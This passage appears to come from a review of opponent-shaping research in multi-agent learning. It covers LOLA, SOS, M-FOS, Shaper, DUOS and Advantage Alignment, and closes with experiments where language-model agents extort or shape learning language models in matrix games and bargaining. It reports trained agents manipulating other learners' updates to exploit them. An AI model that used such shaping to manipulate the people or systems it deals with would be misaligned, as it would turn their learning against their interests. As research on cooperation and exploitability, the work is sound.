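f₁ = f₂ = −½(x + y − 2).

Riders who follow the second pair reach x + y = 2 in one step and stay there, while riders who follow the first overshoot further with every step. Riders predict each other perfectly under either pair, so accurate prediction doesn't determine how they will behave. Two agents that solved the equations separately might choose different solutions and therefore predict each other wrongly. In practice, repeated training runs in the tandem game and matching pennies gave similar rules.

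Letcher and colleagues attribute arrogance to timing. A LOLA agent chooses its update as though the opponent's next step will respond to that update, but the opponent can't see it until the following step. The same explanation applies to consistent agents, which correctly predict each other's next step from their current parameters but still overestimate their influence on it.

Another method, LookAhead, shows that depth of prediction isn't the problem. It predates LOLA and predicts the opponent's next step, but treats that step as something the agent can't affect. *COLA* proves that the higher orders of LookAhead lead to an algorithm called competitive gradient descent, which earlier work had mistaken for the limit of LOLA. This algorithm anticipates opponents to unlimited depth without accounting for any influence on them. As a result, it stays at every stable point in the tandem game but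 defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When only one side is consistent

All the experiments in *COLA* pair two agents that use the same method. None includes an exploiter, a plain defector or even a naive learner as the opponent, so the experiments show how consistent agents treat each other but not whether consistency protects an agent from an opponent that uses a different method. Consistency is a property of a pair of agents, so a COLA agent that meets a naive learner is as wrong about its opponent as two LOLA agents are about each other.

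The tandem game is simple enough to work out such a match by hand. The next table uses a rate of 0.1, which is low enough for the orders to converge, and its last row uses their limit. The last column shows how much the rider's loss rises per step with a LOLA partner, once x + y has settled.

| Rider | x + y when two of them settle | Average loss per rider | Rise in loss per step against LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
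| Naive | 1.00 | 0 | 0.049 |
| LOLA | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Second-order LOLA | 1.12 | 0.14 | 0.026 |
| Third-order LOLA | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.017 |
| Consistent | 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.019 |

Two naive riders do better together than any deeper pair. Against a LOLA rider, the naive rider does worst. It eases off a little at every step while the LOLA rider pedals a little harder, and this never stops because the game doesn't limit how hard anyone can pedal. Deeper opponent modeling slows the losses but doesn't end them, and only another LOLA rider avoids losing ground.

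The second-order rider loses even though its model of its partner is correct. The model predicts that a LOLA rider yields 0.128 for each unit of push, compared with 0.2 for a naive rider, so the expected gain from pushing is smaller and the second-order rider pushes less. Similarly, the learner in the first section gave in because it correctly modeled the extortioner's rule. The same effect may help explain why the second-order agent did slightly worse than LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, though that game is more complicated.

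A rider that modeled nobody and pedaled a little harder each step would beat every rider in the table, because they all ease off when the total rises.

### Giving up some influence

Letcher and colleagues proposed a compromise called Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS). It adds a fraction p of LOLA's shaping term to LookAhead's update, so p = 0 gives LookAhead and p = 1 gives LOLA. At every step, it picks the largest p that meets two conditions. The combined update must not point against LookAhead's, and p must shrink toward zero as the players approach a point where neither has any reason to move. SOS provably settles at a stable point if it starts near one and takes small enough steps.

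In 300 runs of the tandem game at a rate of 0.1, SOS pairs reached an average loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA in its usual approximate form. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat, about as well as LOLA pairs did, while LookAhead pairs mostly defected.

*COLA* reports that SOS and the approximate form of LOLA crashed in Chicken at high look-ahead rates, while COLA swerved.

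Letcher and colleagues tested SOS only in self-play, not against defectors or other shapers. In the tandem game, its first check makes two SOS riders stable, but a less restrained partner, such as a LOLA rider, could exploit it. LookAhead eases off whenever x + y is above 1, and the check makes SOS do the same. At a rate of 0.1, a LOLA rider keeps pushing until the total reaches 1.31, so between those two totals the SOS rider would keep easing off while its partner pushed harder.

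### Shaping without predicting an update

Later methods do not simulate the opponent's learning steps. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the opponent tends to choose actions with a high value, meaning the total reward the opponent can expect after taking the action. It models the probability of each action as proportional to the exponential of that value. The shaper can change these values through its replies. If it defects more often after the opponent defects, defection becomes less valuable to the opponent, and the opponent should learn to defect less.

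Unlike COLA and SOS, LOQA was tested against defectors and other shapers, including trained POLA agents and the meta-learned shapers of Lu and colleagues. The tests used a version of the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid. Two LOQA agents playing each other averaged a reward of about 0.3 each, close to the 0.35 that two unconditional cooperators get. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA averaged −0.05, about the same as POLA's −0.03.

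All of these agents had finished learning before they played each other, and an agent that no longer learns can't be shaped. Their matches can therefore show that a policy retaliates against defectors, but not whether LOQA resists a shaper during training. Some of LOQA's resistance to defectors also came from training against stored earlier versions of itself. Without them, it cooperated less with copies of itself and was easier for defectors to exploit.

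Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA can't shape an opponent that doesn't choose actions by their value. An extortioner that follows a fixed rule is one example.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a single formula. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t with

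A₁(t) + βγ · [sum of the agent's earlier advantages, discounted] · A₂(t),

where A₂ is the opponent's advantage, γ discounts over time and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, it becomes more likely to do things that benefit the opponent. If it has gone badly, it becomes more likely to do things that hurt the opponent. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain conditions, and that LOQA's is the same except for a scaling factor. What began as a prediction of the opponent's next learning step comes out looking a lot like reciprocity.

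They also prove that the formula doesn't move players who are already at a Nash equilibrium, so it avoids LOLA's tendency to move players away from good equilibria. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the formula wouldn't move players away from that either.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, it did about as well as LOQA against the same kinds of frozen opponents, and defectors didn't exploit it. Duque and colleagues also tested it in a bargaining game where two agents bid for items they value differently. Agents trained by a standard method to maximize the pair's total reward cooperated with each other but kept cooperating with selfish agents, who exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and weren't exploited by an agent that always bid the maximum.

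The hardest test was Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples from bushes that die if stripped bare. Five copies of the best Advantage Alignment agent from ten training runs shared the bushes with two exploiters. They scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a baseline trained to exploit gets 1, while the best of the other methods scored 0.94. The winning agents guarded their own bushes and zapped anyone who came near. With a higher β, agents shared more and picked more apples among themselves, but the agents that guarded their bushes did better in the test with exploiters. The protection here came from penalizing intruders, which an agent can do without knowing how they learn.

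Cooperation between two copies of a shaper also doesn't prove that either has anticipated the other. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which companies can pay to reduce climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. The agents ended up with more total wealth than agents trained by standard methods, including standard agents whose investors got extra rewards for funding companies that reduce the risk. The researchers attribute part of this gain to an estimation error. Early in training, an agent's estimates of its future rewards lag behind its improving play, so it overestimates its past advantages. The formula then treats the interaction as having gone well and favors actions that help others. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it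 may have kept the group from settling into selfish play. The agents might be unusually generous to a shaper that joined during that early period. Neither Advantage Alignment project trained an opponent to look for such openings while the agents were still learning.

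## Simulations with meta-learned shapers

Lu and colleagues trained an opponent to look for ways to exploit another agent while that agent was still learning. In their method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), the shaper plays through a learner's entire training run many times and keeps the behavior that earns it the most reward.

### How M-FOS works

M-FOS plays an outer game in which each step is a whole episode of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it goes like this:

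1. Both players start with random policies, each made up of five probabilities of cooperating.
2. They play an episode with those policies. The shaper's payoff for the episode is its reward for that step of the outer game.
3. The learner updates its policy by whatever rule it uses. At the same time, the shaper's neural network takes in the two policies just played and chooses the shaper's policy for the next episode.
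4. After 100 episodes, both players start again with new random policies. Over many such runs, a training algorithm adjusts the shaper's network to raise its total reward per run.

The state of the outer game is therefore the pair of current policies, and the shaper's action is its next policy. The learner's update is part of the transition from one state to the next. LOLA needs a formula for that update, but M-FOS needs only the learner's next policy, so it can train against a learner whose update rule is unknown. M-FOS also adds up rewards over 100 updates, while LOLA accounts for only the next one.

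But M-FOS needs a lot of training. When Lee and colleagues reproduced it for the prisoner's dilemma, they used about 4.2 million complete runs against the learner. Lu and colleagues also trained a separate shaper for each opponent, so their results show how a learner fares against a shaper trained on that kind of learner, which is a much harder test than facing a general-purpose rival.

### LOLA against two kinds of search

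LOLA did hardly better against M-FOS than the naive learner did in the first section. The naive learner averaged −2.14 a round and the shaper −0.51, while LOLA averaged −2.09 and M-FOS −0.73. Even with its foresight, LOLA scored below the −2 it could have had by always defecting.

These figures hide an important detail. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported whichever did better against each opponent. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy in small steps. The other was a genetic algorithm, which tests 2,048 networks at a time and makes new ones by randomly altering the most successful. An appendix gives the results separately, with the shaper's payoff first:

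| Learner | Shaper trained with PPO | Shaper trained by genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |

M-MAML is a naive learner that starts from a trained policy. Lu and colleagues trained this starting policy to do well over a whole run in which both players learn naively, and it ended up close to tit-for-tat.

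If the shaper had been trained only with PPO, LOLA would have seemed safe. The two scored equally at close to full cooperation, which passes all four tests of protection from the first section. But a shaper trained with genetic search pushed LOLA below its security level. Genetic search is a form of global search, a threat that LOLA's researchers had named but not tested.

The two shapers had the same information and looked equally far ahead, so extra depth can't explain why one exploited LOLA and the other didn't. The PPO-trained shaper may have got stuck at mutual cooperation because every small change from there made it worse off, whereas a genetic search can jump to a very different strategy. The result looks more like a previously untested weakness in LOLA than evidence that each level of opponent modeling can be exploited by a deeper one.

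The learners also rank in opposite orders under the two searches, with LOLA doing best against PPO and worst against the genetic search, and the naive learner doing the reverse. Since neither search reliably finds the most damaging strategy, the shaper's payoffs in the table are only lower bounds on what a shaper could get. If we take each learner's worse result, LOLA's foresight added 0.05 a round compared with naive learning, and M-MAML's good starting policy added 0.28.

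In matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 per round from the naive learner and 0.19 from LOLA, though either opponent would have broken even on average by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

### Seeing the shaper's next policy

The naive learner did badly partly because it updated slowly. The opponent from the first section that finds a near-best reply to the shaper's next policy doesn't have this problem, but Lu and colleagues' shaper still extorted it and averaged −0.71.

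If this opponent cooperated in every round, as it should against an extortioner, it would have averaged about −1.58. Better prediction would then have recovered roughly half a point per round that the naive learner lost by learning slowly, but the shaper would still have kept most of the gains from cooperation.

Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, explain this result in terms of commitment. An opponent that sees a policy and then best responds to it is the follower that the Stackelberg value assumes, so the shaper's best plan is to act as the leader. They argue that most shaping methods approximate this plan. LOLA, for instance, uses one gradient step in place of the opponent's best response, while M-FOS learns from experience how the opponent responds. They also built a method that samples possible policies for both players and moves toward the one that scores highest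 once the opponent has responded. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored −0.73 against a naive learner, which scored −1.98. Neither shaper reached the Stackelberg value of −0.5 in these matches.

### Chicken and the first move

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player who drives straight while the other swerves gains 1, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses, and if both drive straight, they lose 100 each. These are the average payoffs:

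| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Naive | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| M-FOS, random opening policy | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS, chosen opening policy | LOLA | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| M-MAML | LOLA | −0.42 | 0.40 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |

From most random starting points, LOLA drives straight with high probability after a single update. By the time M-FOS can choose a policy, the sensible response is therefore to swerve. Although M-FOS had trained extensively against LOLA and could plan 100 episodes ahead, it lost to LOLA, which plans only one update ahead.

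Lu and colleagues then let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well. Its payoff rose by 1.44 a round and LOLA's fell to −1.50, below the −1 LOLA could have guaranteed itself by always swerving. The two payoffs add up to zero except in a crash, when the pair lose 200 between them, so their combined average of −1 means they crashed in roughly one round in 200. Two LOLA agents playing each other crashed in about 86% of rounds.

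The same advantage can appear between players of equal depth. In the Chicken experiments of *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), two LOLA learners had different look-ahead rates, meaning that they assumed different sizes for their opponent's learning step. The one that assumed the larger step mostly drove straight and got the other to swerve almost every time. The paper compares always driving straight to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A driver who sees this should swerve, and a more accurate model of the other driver makes the reason to swerve clearer.

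Commitment fails when both players try it. Levi and colleagues call games like Chicken "non-coincidental", meaning that if both players act as leaders, the result isn't an equilibrium. Their remedy is to let an agent pursue something other than its own payoff, such as the payoff of whichever player is doing worse, while still assuming that the opponent will best respond. They illustrate this with the tandem game, with each rider's force limited to a fixed range:

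| Riders' aims | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both selfish | −30.00, −30.00 |
| First selfish, second fair-minded | −6.24, −11.24 |
| Both fair-minded | 0, 0 |

A rider earns more by being fair-minded, whatever the other rider does. But a fair-minded rider with a selfish partner still loses nearly twice as much as the partner does.

Levi and colleagues also let an agent learn which aim earns it the most by trying different aims over many rounds of learning. In Chicken, it learned to be selfish against naive learners and fair-minded against copies of itself, which avoided the crashes. An opponent that always drove straight would presumably teach it to swerve, so the method seems better at preventing disasters between similar agents than at resisting an opponent that won't back down.

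### Practicing against other shapers

Lu and colleagues took a different approach to pairing two shapers, letting M-FOS agents train against each other. But when two agents learn side by side, the outcome can depend heavily on where they start, and they may settle on a bad equilibrium.

Lu and colleagues therefore started each agent against naive learners and gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. They drew on cognitive hierarchies, in which players respond to a mixture of less sophisticated players, and on Harsanyi and Selten's "tracing procedure", which selects an equilibrium by starting everyone from a shared guess about how rational players behave and letting them adjust to one another. In the code that Lee and colleagues followed, the chance of meeting a naive learner falls steadily, reaching zero about two-thirds of the way through training.

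In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents trained this way averaged −1.01 each, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. In Chicken, they averaged −0.01, so they avoided the crashes that LOLA pairs suffered. Lee and colleagues reproduced the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but when they ran the original code on the Coin Game, only one run in three reached their threshold for cooperation.

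During training, this avoids the regress that arises in LOLA. Each agent adjusts to whatever the other does, without assuming how deeply the other reasons, so a deeper opponent violates no assumption.

The regress can start again after training, because the finished network is a fixed rule for choosing the next policy. A new shaper could train against it just as M-FOS trained against LOLA. Lu and colleagues report no such experiment, so the score of −1.01 shows how two agents that trained together perform against each other, not that either is hard to exploit.

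Another shaper might also interfere earlier, while M-FOS is still training. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a Cooperative AI Foundation commentary from the M-FOS team, calls this possibility "Meta-M-FOS" and predicts that such an agent could learn to exploit M-FOS.

The regress may become computationally impractical before it reaches any theoretical limit. If Meta-M-FOS needed as many training runs of M-FOS as M-FOS needs of a naive learner, it would require about 18 trillion naive-learner runs. More efficient methods could reduce this a lot, but each level would still multiply the computation needed for the level below. The commentary warns that if protection against extortion comes from ever more capable learning algorithms, people who can't afford them will be left exposed. It suggests that agents could instead detect extortion and punish it or refuse to play. No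 opponent in the M-FOS experiments did this, except possibly M-FOS itself in self-play.

### Shaping from memory

In these small games, M-FOS reads the learner's exact policy, an advantage it usually wouldn't have elsewhere. Hiding that policy gives the learner some protection. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, Lee and colleagues tested a version of M-FOS that sees only the moves from the last match. A naive learner averaged 1.83 against this version and 1.08 against the one that reads policies.

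A shaper can make up for some of this missing information with more memory. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shaper, a single neural network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. This memory records what happened within an episode, which Shaper needs to reward and punish the learner, and how the learner has changed between episodes.

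In Khan and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Shaper averaged −0.1 and the naive learner −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 and its learner −2.3. The naive learner would have done far better against either by always defecting. In matching pennies, Shaper won 0.9 a round, while the Good Shepherd, a similar method without memory, won nothing.

Khan and colleagues then made the learner stop updating after two episodes, without giving the shaper any signal of the change. Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen policy, defecting whether the learner had frozen while cooperating or while defecting. On average, Shaper got −0.8 and the learner −2.0. A version of Shaper without memory between episodes kept playing as before and got −1.25. So stopping updates protects a learner only if its final policy is hard to exploit.

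Success in more complicated games can be harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues found that in the Coin Game, a trained agent could grab every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner never learned anything. The Good Shepherd did about as well there as Shaper, because the positions of players and coins often reveal what the players did earlier. In Lu and colleagues' Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner's −24.62. Some of that lead could therefore come from skill at collecting coins. However, the learner did start taking more coins of its own color, as it would if M-FOS were shaping it.

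### Shapers that meet strangers

Khan and colleagues also matched shapers that had trained only against naive learners. They used a grid-world prisoner's dilemma in which players gather cooperate and defect tokens, and the mix a player holds determines how likely it is to cooperate when it meets the other player. The table shows how many points the player on the left earned per episode:

| Player | Facing Shaper | Facing M-FOS | Facing the Good Shepherd |
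|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 21.49 | 23.88 | 24.35 |
| Shaper | 16.48 | 7.32 | 28.61 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 16.25 | 1.35 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 1.91 | 0 |

Two naive learners earned only 5.56 each, so being shaped benefited them greatly. Shaper achieved this partly by collecting the defect tokens early, so the learner played cooperatively and found that cooperation was rewarded. The naive learner earned more against both Shaper and M-FOS than any of the shapers did. The shapers had learned to shape a player that adapts, and they often did badly with a partner that was trying to shape them. In these matches between shapers, neither side changed its network, though Shaper and M-FOS could adjust their play using memory.

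Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2026 tournament with different games. They again trained M-FOS and Shaper against naive learners and then matched them with opponents they had never met. Their Shaper fell slightly short of their target for reproducing it in the prisoner's dilemma, but it was still a strong player. These were the average payoffs per round:

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
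|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive | 3.88, 1.08 | 3.91, 0.98 | 3.93, 3.94 |
| Shaper and naive | 3.53, 1.57 | 3.92, 0.98 | 3.82, 3.85 |
| M-FOS and Shaper | 1.42, 1.35 | 0.06, 0.26 | 3.97, 3.97 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS and Shaper ended up close to mutual defection. In Chicken, they crashed almost all the time, even though a crash scores 0 in this version and swerving always scores at least 1. They had no trouble in stag hunt, where both players want the same outcome. This fits Levi and colleagues' account, in which two leaders clash only when they want different outcomes.

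In Chicken, the naive learner also had a higher average score over the whole tournament (1.53) than M-FOS (1.34) or Shaper (1.35). It earned little against the shapers, but it never kept driving straight at them.

Lee and colleagues' agent, DUOS, trained with a wider range of partners. After each match, a small network takes the agent's record of play as input and adjusts its probability of cooperating in each situation. In the first stage of training, 40% of the weight was on matches with copies of itself, 40% on naive learners, and the rest on players that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS earned 1.73 against M-FOS and 1.93 against Shaper, though it had not trained against either. Both opponents earned slightly more than DUOS, but all three agents did better in these matches than M-FOS and Shaper did against each other. DUOS had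 the highest average score in the tournament even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.

DUOS exploited naive learners at least as much as the other shapers did. Against one such learner, it earned 3.96 a round while the learner earned 0.90. By the end, the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When Lee and colleagues ran the same learner against DUOS's final policy, held fixed from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. DUOS got its results by changing its policy over time, so a learner with access only to DUOS's current policy would have missed how the shaping worked.

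### Training against exploiters

Even a varied set of training partners leaves out the opponent that a determined rival would train. Lee and colleagues therefore added the exploiter stage mentioned in the first section. Six times, they froze DUOS, trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it, added that exploiter to the training partners and resumed DUOS's training. The exploiters had access to DUOS's current policy and chose their own policies after DUOS had updated.

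To measure the effect, they trained another exploiter from scratch and compared its payoff with what a simple reference strategy earned against DUOS. In matching pennies, the exploiter's advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144 a round, with a drop in all ten runs. DUOS had narrowly lost to M-FOS and Shaper before the extra training, and narrowly beat them after it. But DUOS could still be exploited, whereas the equilibrium strategy in this game, tossing a fair coin, can't be exploited at all.

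In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter's advantage over tit-for-tat fell from 0.106 to 0.078. It fell in only three of five runs, so the change could easily be due to chance. The advantage was fairly low to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

Exploiter training clearly helped in only one of these two games, and it relies on the designers' search finding the weaknesses that a future opponent would find. Lu and colleagues' two versions of M-FOS show how easily a search can miss a weakness. The training partners replace the explicit opponent model used in LOLA, and gaps among them matter in the same way as false assumptions in a model.

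Chicken shows that low exploitability can itself be expensive. Lee and colleagues compared a version of DUOS trained in the prisoner's dilemma with one trained in Chicken, and matched both with M-FOS in Chicken:

| DUOS's training game | DUOS's payoff | M-FOS's payoff | Exploiter's advantage over tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Chicken | 0.98 | 3.87 | 0.89 |

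The version of DUOS trained in the prisoner's dilemma does not swerve. An exploiter gains almost nothing extra from it, but this version earns about a ninth of what it could get by always swerving. The version trained in Chicken swerves, which earns it nearly nine times as much as the other version and gives M-FOS almost the highest payoff it could get. In a tournament without Shaper, swerving raised DUOS's average score from 1.81 to 2.11 but dropped it from first place to third, because its rivals gained even more.

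## Experiments with sequence models and language-model agents

In most of the simulations so far, the learners change their policies between games. Sequence models, which are networks that read the record of play and pick the next move, can also adapt during a game while their weights stay the same, as can language models. Because of this in-context learning, a shaper can influence how the model adapts within a game as well as how later training changes its weights.

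### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, tried to explain why agents that shape each other sometimes end up cooperating. They used the prisoner's dilemma from the first section with 2 added to every payoff, so mutual defection yields 0 and mutual cooperation yields 1. Some agents were naive learners, and others were "learning-aware", meaning they maximized their total payoff over many games while their partner learned from one game to the next.

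On this account, a learning-aware agent that meets naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting. If two such extortioners then train against each other, both become cooperative, because each faces a partner whose strategy rewards cooperation, and the terms become less unfair. This would also explain why Lu and colleagues could get M-FOS agents to cooperate by first training each one against naive learners.

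The third step combines naive learners and learning-aware agents in one population. Games against naive learners move an agent from constant defection toward extortion, and games against other learning-aware agents move it from extortion toward cooperation. In these mixed groups, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other. In groups without naive learners, they kept defecting against each other, because they saw no one learn from one game to the next and so had no evidence that their own play could change a partner's.

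The farsighted agents therefore reached a fair outcome with each other only when there were shortsighted agents to extort. Without them, the farsighted agents were safe in the same way as an agent that always defects, and they earned just as little.

Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA in the same way. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. After a few simulated learning steps, this learner still plays much like the real partner, so both pressures act on the agent. After many steps, the learner has moved far from the partner's policy, and only the pressure to extort remains. Pairs of LOLA agents did worse together when they looked many steps ahead, because each was trying to extort the other. Looking further ahead also made LOLA better at exploiting naive learners, and a policy trained with 20 simulated steps successfully extorted a new naive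 learner.

The same researchers then trained recurrent networks, which remember earlier games, without access to any agent's parameters. Naive learners usually update on a batch of games, so a single move barely affects what they learn. The researchers' training method adds up these small effects. The resulting agents extorted naive learners and, after training in a mixed group, cooperated with each other. With M-FOS's training rule, the whole group defected. When trained against M-FOS agents, the new agents also got them to cooperate, so it seems possible to shape a shaper during its own training, as the M-FOS team had predicted.

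In a game where apples grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river, the learning-aware agents shaped naive learners into doing more than their share of the cleaning. But the naive learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods.

### Learning within a single game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that the separate naive learners aren't necessary if the agents themselves learn during each game. The agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round games of the same prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that depended only on the previous round, with its five probabilities of cooperating chosen at random. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they had.

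The researchers trained agents with two methods: advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the course of a game, including the agent's own moves. The agent then simulates the next 15 rounds and becomes somewhat more likely to make the moves that turn out well. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 random seeds.

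To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it faced and to switch to the best response within the game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation look like the best response.
3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each drew the other toward cooperation during the game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

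The frozen agent in the second stage no longer learned by updating its weights, but it still adapted during each game, which was enough to make it exploitable.

The A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25 a round, while the PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9. The PPI extortioner still got more than its victim, but less than each player would get if both always cooperated. The A2C extortioner also played irregularly, and Weis and colleagues think it may have found a complicated adversarial strategy that worked on that particular network. The third stage was also less stable with A2C, and some pairs went back to defecting.

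### Is inference the opening?

In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, the researchers told each agent at the start of the game who it was facing. The agent received the opponent's exact probabilities if the opponent was a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros if it was another learner. With this information, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

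Weis and colleagues take this to mean that having to infer the opponent leads agents to cooperate. An agent that already knows its opponent has no reason to learn during the game, so nobody can extort it by influencing what it learns, and the pressure toward cooperation disappears. On this reading, inferring who the opponent is both exposes an agent to shaping and makes cooperation possible.

The second stage supports the first half of that claim, since the new agent did extort the frozen one by exploiting the frozen agent's inferences. But extortion doesn't require inference. As the first section showed, a learner that knows the extortioner's exact rule gives in sooner than one that has to discover it. The frozen agent is vulnerable because, although it reasons well about its opponent's choices, it best responds as though the opponent's strategy were fixed, as it was for every opponent in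 training.

The ablation has another possible explanation. An agent that can't tell opponents apart at first has to open the same way against all of them, so what it learns from one kind carries over to the other. Early in mixed training, the agents did seem to start each game by trying to extort, and defected heavily once they recognized a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate. A label lets the agent keep two separate policies, so its policy for learners develops only in games against learners. In a second ablation, agents that trained only against other learners also ended up defecting. The explanation from Meulemans and colleagues would also predict this, because it requires both pressures to act on the same policy.

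The label changed two things at once, and other labels could separate them:

| What the agent is told | Does it still need to infer fixed strategies? | Can it treat learners separately from the start? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | Cooperation |
| The exact strategy, or zeros for a learner | No | Yes | Defection |
| Only "fixed" or "learner" | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| A strategy for every opponent, with a made-up one for learners | No | No | Not tested |

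If agents in the third row defected, separate treatment would be enough to explain the original result. If they cooperated, the explanation based on inference would look much stronger. The fourth row is harder to interpret because agents might learn to distrust the label.

The labeled agents aren't an example of good protection either. Always defecting makes them hard to exploit, but they earn about 0 a round with each other, while the unlabeled agents earn close to 1. Weis and colleagues don't report training a new exploiter against the cooperative agents from the mixed population, so it isn't known whether those agents resist extortion or only cooperate with others trained in the same way.

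### Language models as shapers and targets

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extended the question to language models that keep updating their weights. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. They chose each move by producing a single letter, such as "C" or "D", with no written reasoning.

The learner's prompt described the game and gave the result of the last round. After every 20-round game, a standard reinforcement-learning method updated the learner's weights to increase its payoff. The shaper used a method called ShapeLLM, which added to its prompt a running count of each outcome over a series of five games. ShapeLLM updated the shaper's weights only at the end of the series, to increase its total payoff across all five games. The shaper could therefore see signs that the learner was changing and be rewarded for causing those changes.

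After training, each pair played 100 more games. These are the average payoffs per round, with the payoff the learner could have guaranteed itself in the last column:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and learner | Learner's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 1 |
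| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper defected. The shaper got more than the Stackelberg value, which is the most a fixed strategy can get against a player that best responds, and is about 3.67 with these payoffs. It did this by cooperating less and less during training. A learner that almost never defects gets little evidence that defecting would raise its payoff, which may be why this one didn't recover. If so, better exploration might have helped it more than a better model of the shaper.

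Shaping can also benefit the learner. In stag hunt, 90% of the pairs settled on the worse outcome without a shaper, while all of them reached the better outcome with one. When the researchers gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

All the learners were exploited, however often they cooperated at the start. The researchers varied the starting policy by using different letters for the two actions, so that learners began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, their final payoffs were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively. Learners that started less cooperative took longer to exploit, but the final difference was trivial.

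The shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success. When one of two naive learners also saw a count of the outcomes in the current game, the prisoner's dilemma still ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, that learner seemed to gain an advantage, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the opponent's starting policy.

All the targets in these experiments were naive learners built on the same small model, and none wrote out reasoning before choosing. The results show that language models can shape and be shaped, but they can't show whether a model that reasoned about the shaper would have done better.

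### Training a model to resist

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to build a language model that cooperates but is hard to exploit. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce one. Models from several families became greedy when trained to maximize their own payoffs, including some that had started out fairly cooperative.

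The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, the reciprocity-like formula described among the gradient-based shapers, to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and also trained the model against stored earlier versions of itself. In Trust-and-Split, their most demanding game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately gets rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the coins are split in proportion to the claims.

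Two honest players who give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 each. Two players who always claim everything average 27.5, which is also what anyone can guarantee by claiming everything. The table shows what the trained models earned, with the first player's payoff first:

| Pair | Average payoffs per round |
|---|---|
| Two greedy models | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Two models trained to maximize the pair's total | 49.9, 49.9 |
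| Model trained on the total, greedy model | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 41.6, 41.6 |
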